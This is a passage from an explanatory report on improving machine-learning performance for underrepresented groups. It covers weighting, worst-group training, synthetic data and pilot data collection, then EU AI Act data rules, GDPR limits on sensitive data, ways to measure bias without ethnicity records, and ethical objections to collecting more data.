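Weights can also fail in large networks because these networks may fit every training example almost perfectly. The errors are then close to zero, and multiplying them by ten changes very little. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) summarises earlier work in which discarding majority examples reduced a minority's error in such networks but upweighting the minority did not. It also cites a finding that fine-tuning a pretrained model on a small balanced dataset can make it more robust than fine-tuning it on a large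 unbalanced one.

Rolf and colleagues found that weighting had little effect in their census and online-course data and made results worse for book reviews. In the two image datasets, weighting and worst-group training helped most when one group was very scarce, but a better mix of groups in the training data would have helped more.

The best method also depends on dataset size. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), weighting was the most stable choice for datasets of 4,795 bird images and 19,124 skin images, where undersampling would have left too few examples. With 162,770 celebrity photographs, very large weights made training unstable, and undersampling worked better.

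Resampling also need not aim for perfect balance. Pan and colleagues started from an unbalanced set of bird images on which accuracy for the worst-served group was 37.6%. Oversampling to an even split left it at 36.6%, while oversampling to an uneven split given by their formula raised it to 54.1%. Undersampling to that same uneven split raised it to 84.8%. For undersampling to an even split, they report 83.7% for the worst-served group but an average of 77.7% across the groups. One of these figures must be wrong, since an average cannot be lower than the worst result. They also chose this starting point because their theory predicted a large advantage there.

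Worst-group training changes each group's weight during training. The standard version, Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), keeps shifting weight towards the group with the highest current error. It can help a lot when ordinary training performs poorly on a group. In one test from *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), in which conditions changed after training, accuracy on the worst-served group was only 8% with ordinary training, 56% with Group DRO and 61% with the paper's own method.

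Developers don't always need to know each person's group. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares a new method with others on five tabular datasets. The new method averaged 72.6% worst-group accuracy when it estimated the groups and 73.7% when it was given the true groups. Group DRO averaged 71.8% with the true groups.

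All these methods rely on the few examples from a group being typical of it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests what happens when a minority group's examples differ between the training and test data. On photographs of celebrities, one leading method's worst-group accuracy dropped by about 35%. If a hospital's few patients from a group are all young, giving them more weight will improve the model for young patients but may not help the group's older patients.

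### Synthetic examples

Synthetic data are examples that a program makes from real ones. SMOTE, a simple and widely used method, picks two similar members of a group and creates a new one between them. From patients with blood pressures of 120 and 140, it might create one with 132. This is reasonable if a patient whose measurements fall between those of two sick patients would also be sick. Image generators can produce more varied examples, and a generator trained on outside data can add information that the dataset lacks.

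In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) compared synthetic data with weighting in a simulation. They kept the training set at 6,000 cases while reducing one group from 3,000 to 60, and measured the gap between the groups in the share of positive cases that the model detected. Using SMOTE to add synthetic cases to the smaller group reduced this gap substantially, and generally by more than weighting did, but the results became unstable with the smallest groups.

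In their theory, balancing with synthetic examples is equivalent to weighting when the generator is perfect and data is unlimited. Any advantage over weighting must therefore come from filling gaps between scarce examples or from outside information. An imperfect generator reduces the guaranteed improvement by an amount proportional to the square root of its error, so cutting the error to a quarter only halves that reduction.

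*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) reports a similar result for medical images. The experiment added 40,000 synthetic scan slices, balanced by age and sex, to different amounts of real data. With all 58,499 real slices, adding the synthetic slices raised the score for the worst-served of ten groups from 0.17 to 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only 500 real slices, the same synthetic slices made the model worse. Synthetic data thus helped most when real data were plentiful, though a large dataset can still contain few examples from a particular group.

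Training first on synthetic X-rays and then on real ones may be safer. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), this improved results in every demographic group. It reduced the gap between age-and-sex groups by 25% on X-rays from Stanford, 20% on those from the National Institutes of Health and 5.5% on those from Boston. The last reduction, from 0.110 to 0.104, is well within the margin of error.

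A generator trained on the same unbalanced data may also draw a rare group badly. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) warns that such images give the model a distorted picture of the patients the developer wanted to help, and can widen the disparity. Developers should always test on real cases and have experts inspect the synthetic images of each group separately.

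### A pilot before collecting

These findings fit together better than their headlines suggest. Rolf and colleagues' result applies when the model still has something specific to learn about a group and the new examples come from the same population as the test cases. Alloula and colleagues' result applies when a trained model already represents the groups alike, so that σ in the scaling formula is close to zero. The intensive-care results apply when the new examples come from somewhere else, where the same measurements may go with different outcomes. A developer rarely knows in advance which situation holds, but a few hundred new examples can often show it:

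1. Set aside several hundred labelled cases from the group, taken from the place where people will use the model, and never train on them.
2. Collect 400 new examples from the group and 400 from the population as a whole, and label them all by the same standard.
3. Compare the outcome rate in the group's new examples with the rate in its test cases.
4. Train models on the existing data plus 0, 100, 200 and 400 of the group's examples, and another on the existing data plus the 400 general ones. Repeat each with at least five random draws.
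5. Try weights and undersampling on the existing data, since they require no collection.

| What happens to the group's error | Likely reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| It falls mainly with the group's own examples | The model lacks knowledge specific to the group | Collect more from the group |
| It falls about equally with either kind | The model needs more data in general | Collect whichever is cheaper |
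| It stays the same | The error is near its floor, or the pilot is too small | Check the labels, the sensors and the margin of error |
| It rises with the group's own examples | The new source differs from the place of use | Find a better source, or recalibrate on local cases |

The pilot can guide the next round of collection, but it cannot predict the result of a much larger one, because that prediction depends heavily on p. Suppose the group's error is 20% with 100 of its own examples and 15% with 400. If p is 0.5, the formula predicts an error of 12.5% with 1,600 examples and 10.3% with 100,000. If p is 0.25, it predicts 11.5% and 6.0%.

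Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to choose the split between genres for a larger dataset. On average, their choice gave a lower error for the worse-served genre than either an even split or the population's own proportions. But when they repeated the pilot ten times, the recommended share of one genre in a dataset of 40,000 ranged from 0.002% to 82%. Collecting in stages is safer than relying on one small pilot, for example by doubling the group's examples and measuring its error again before deciding whether to continue.

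## What do law and consent require and allow?

To count or enlarge a small group in a dataset, a developer usually has to know who belongs to it. European privacy law restricts the use of attributes such as ethnicity and health, but a newer European law will require developers of some AI systems to look for biases they may not be able to detect without those attributes. An older objection, which no permission to process data can settle, is that some people would be better off if nobody collected more data about them.

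### What Article 10 requires

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets data rules in Article 10 that apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as judging a person's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026), or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside assessment before sale. A general-purpose chatbot normally meets neither condition, so Article 10 does not govern most of the web text discussed earlier.

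The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. The data must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible", and must suit the place and setting where people will use the system. A lender that trains a model on city customers would have to consider whether the model suits rural ones. If a system involves no training, the rules cover only its test data.

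The Act sensibly ties the standard to the system's intended purpose and does not specify whether the data should be a miniature or a coverage sample. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used, which seems to rule out a miniature with only a handful of people from one of them. Developers may meet the criteria by combining several datasets, so they could add a coverage sample to a miniature. According to recital 67, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the labels should be representative too.

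Developers must also examine their data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to reduce any they find. Under Article 10, this applies especially to feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect its future inputs. A dictation app that drives away speakers of one dialect has such a loop, though it would probably not count as high-risk.

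### What changed in 2026

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Article 10 applies to | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

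Many systems will be exempt from the rules for longer. A company that sells one unit of a credit-scoring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 10, as long as the design does not change significantly. For systems that public authorities will use, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit the data rules for some regulated products where other EU law gives at least equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify the cases.

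Discrimination law applies in the meantime. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes two 2025 rulings, one by the Dutch human rights institute and one by the French equalities regulator, that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory. Both rulings followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which found that men and women were shown the advertisements at very different rates.

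### When developers may use sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age or sex. A lender that does not know its applicants' ethnicity cannot directly measure whether its model rejects one ethnic group too often. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) discusses the resulting clash between data protection and non-discrimination law.

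Article 10(5) of the original AI Act contained an exception for this, but only for providers of high-risk systems, roughly the companies that develop them or commission their development. The Omnibus moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use them. Article 4a already applies, so developers can prepare before the duties begin. It does not require the newly included providers and deployers to check for bias.

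The processing must be strictly necessary. In January 2026, according to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies urged legislators to keep that condition, and the final text does. A company must also:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- limit reuse and apply strong security, including pseudonyms in place of names;
- control and document who has access;
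- not let other parties receive or access the data;
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
- record why it needed the data.

Deletion protects people if the company later changes hands or suffers a breach, but it makes the next audit harder because the company cannot use the same records of applicants' ethnicity to test next year's model. An audit may also find a gap that nobody knows how to close. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* notes that having data on ethnicity does not guarantee that a developer can build a non-discriminatory system.

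### Standards and medical guidance

European standards are supposed to define the AI Act's phrase "sufficiently representative" in terms a developer can measure. Following them is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the rules it covers. The first standard cited for the AI Act, on 14 October 2026, covers quality management.

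The two standards that matter most for data are not finished. prEN 18284 will define ways to measure a dataset's representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. It was still under development in July 2026 (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). prEN 18283, which concerns bias, is further along, and its draft opened for public comment in October. Davenport, who convenes the working group, included bias in annotations in a June 2025 outline (*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, 2025).

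DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the bias standard covers, among other things, bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". This could give companies a lot of discretion. A lender that never specified similar error rates across ethnic groups might argue that unequal rates are not unwanted bias. Napolitano warns that the standards' interpretation of fairness will in effect decide what compliance means. The development of the standards is also hard for outsiders to follow, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a November request that the Commission make it more open.

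In the United States, the FDA reviews many medical AI products before sale. In 2021 it issued joint principles with the Canadian and British regulators, one of which is that study participants and datasets should represent the intended patients. In January 2025 it published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which recommends that manufacturers explain how their training and test data represent the people the device is for, and report performance for relevant subgroups. FDA guidance is not binding, even in final form, but a manufacturer that ignores it risks questions and delays during review. The FDA can also authorise planned changes to a model in advance, which could suit a company that wants to add patients from a scarce group to its training data in stages.

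### Checking for bias without a list of everyone's ethnicity

Article 4a requires companies to consider other data first, so the alternatives matter legally as well as practically. Suppose a lender has 1,000 creditworthy applicants, 200 of them from an ethnic minority. Its model wrongly rejects 30% of the minority applicants and 10% of the others, a gap of 20 percentage points. Four methods would give the lender different information about that gap.

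| Method | Gap the lender would measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-report | 10 points | People who answer may differ from those who don't |
| Trusted third party | 20 points, if its records are complete | Somebody else must lawfully hold the data |
| Area averages | 20 points, if location has no effect of its own | Local differences can look like ethnic ones |
| Inferred ethnicity | About 13 points | Wrong guesses, made without people's knowledge |

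**Voluntary self-report** lets people describe themselves or decline to answer. Suppose the lender asks after its decision, and 20 of the 60 wrongly rejected minority applicants answer, along with 80 of the 140 accepted ones. The measured rejection rate is then 20%, and half the gap disappears. Asking before the decision avoids this bias, but applicants may fear that the answer will count against them. Consent is also doubtful if people think they need to answer to get a loan.

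**A trusted third party**, such as a statistics office, can match the lender's decisions with ethnicity records and return only the rates for each group. The lender isn't given any individual's ethnicity, although rates for very small groups can reveal it. Article 4a doesn't fit this arrangement well, because a lender that relies on it to collect ethnicity data may not pass the data to other parties. The third party would probably need its own legal basis for holding the data. Airbnb used a related method to study discrimination by hosts, in which an outside partner judged guests' perceived race from first names and photographs. Airbnb then analysed the results without linking them to named accounts.

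Lenders can use area averages to estimate how a model's error rates differ by ethnicity without collecting individual ethnicity data. If minorities make up 10% of one district and 50% of another, and the model wrongly rejects 12% of creditworthy applicants in the first and 20% in the second, the trend implies error rates of 10% for non-minority applicants and 30% for minority applicants. This 20-point gap is correct if each group's error rate is the same in both districts. But the same figures could arise if the model treated everyone in the second district more harshly, regardless of ethnicity, and census totals can't distinguish the two explanations.

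Inferring ethnicity from names and addresses is common in the United States, where the law generally forbids lenders to ask about it except for mortgages. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to the minority, and minority members are three times as likely as others to live in the applicant's district. The odds that the applicant belongs to the minority are then 0.4/0.6 × 3 = 2 to 1, or a 67% probability. If such guesses are right for 90% of each group, about 31% of the applicants assigned to the minority will belong to the majority, and the measured gap will shrink to about 13 points. Inferring ethnicity does not avoid privacy law, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data revealing a sensitive trait indirectly have the same protection as data that record it directly.

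Asking people to report their own attributes seems the best starting point where they can refuse without consequences, with a third party handling the most sensitive attributes. A gap measured using area averages or inferred attributes can justify a closer look, but a small gap is poor evidence that a model is fair.

### The case against collecting more

In October 2019 the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors working for Google had sought out people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and offered them $5 gift cards to have their faces scanned. Several workers told the newspaper that managers had encouraged them to hurry people through the consent form and describe the task as a game or survey, without making clear that the phone was recording faces. Google said it wanted its Pixel 4 phone's face-unlock feature to work for a wide range of people. It suspended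 the project and began an investigation.

If these accounts from unnamed workers are accurate, the project pursued a reasonable aim, better coverage of darker skin, by taking advantage of people who badly needed $5. Few of the homeless people in Atlanta were likely to buy the phone. A quota can create pressure to recruit this way, because a contractor with a target for a scarce group has a reason to go wherever people are least likely to refuse, and the finished dataset would look more representative as a result.

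Fair pay and honest recruitment would address that complaint, but not the fear of surveillance. During the German occupation of the Netherlands, officials found Jewish residents by using population registers that recorded religion. The registers' compilers had not intended this use. A dataset that links names to ethnicity or sexual orientation carries a similar risk, even if it was created for a good purpose. This risk is the best argument for the deletion rule in Article 4a.

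Some critics also object to making certain systems work better. In a 2019 essay, the writer Zoé Samudzi argued against improving face recognition for Black people, because police could use it against them. But police can still use a system on people who were left out of its training data. In 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a face-recognition system wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Such errors can harm people the system was never trained on, though an accurate system can still help the police watch them.

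Contributors keep some control over their data if they can withdraw consent, as the people photographed for FHIBE can. Withdrawal works well for test data, which a developer can replace. Withdrawing a photograph from a training set does not remove its influence from models already trained on it, and other people may have kept copies. Developers should explain these limits to contributors before they consent.

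Community control addresses harms that individual consent does not, since one person's data can help a company draw conclusions about their relatives or everyone who speaks their language. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered recordings from Māori speakers to build its own speech-recognition tools, and it keeps the data under a licence meant to ensure that Māori benefit. This works because the community has an institution its members trust. It is harder to say who could negotiate for everyone over 75, or for all people with dark skin.

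A developer can also decide not to build the system. The AI Act bans some practices outright, such as building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. For other systems, developers should decide whether to build before they recruit anyone, and the people whose data they want should have a real say in the decision. Collecting data is easiest to justify when contributors or people like them will benefit, as patients may from better skin-cancer detection. It is also easier to justify collecting enough data to test a model than enough to train one. Testing a model on a few hundred people from a group can reveal a serious failure and perhaps persuade the developer to stop.
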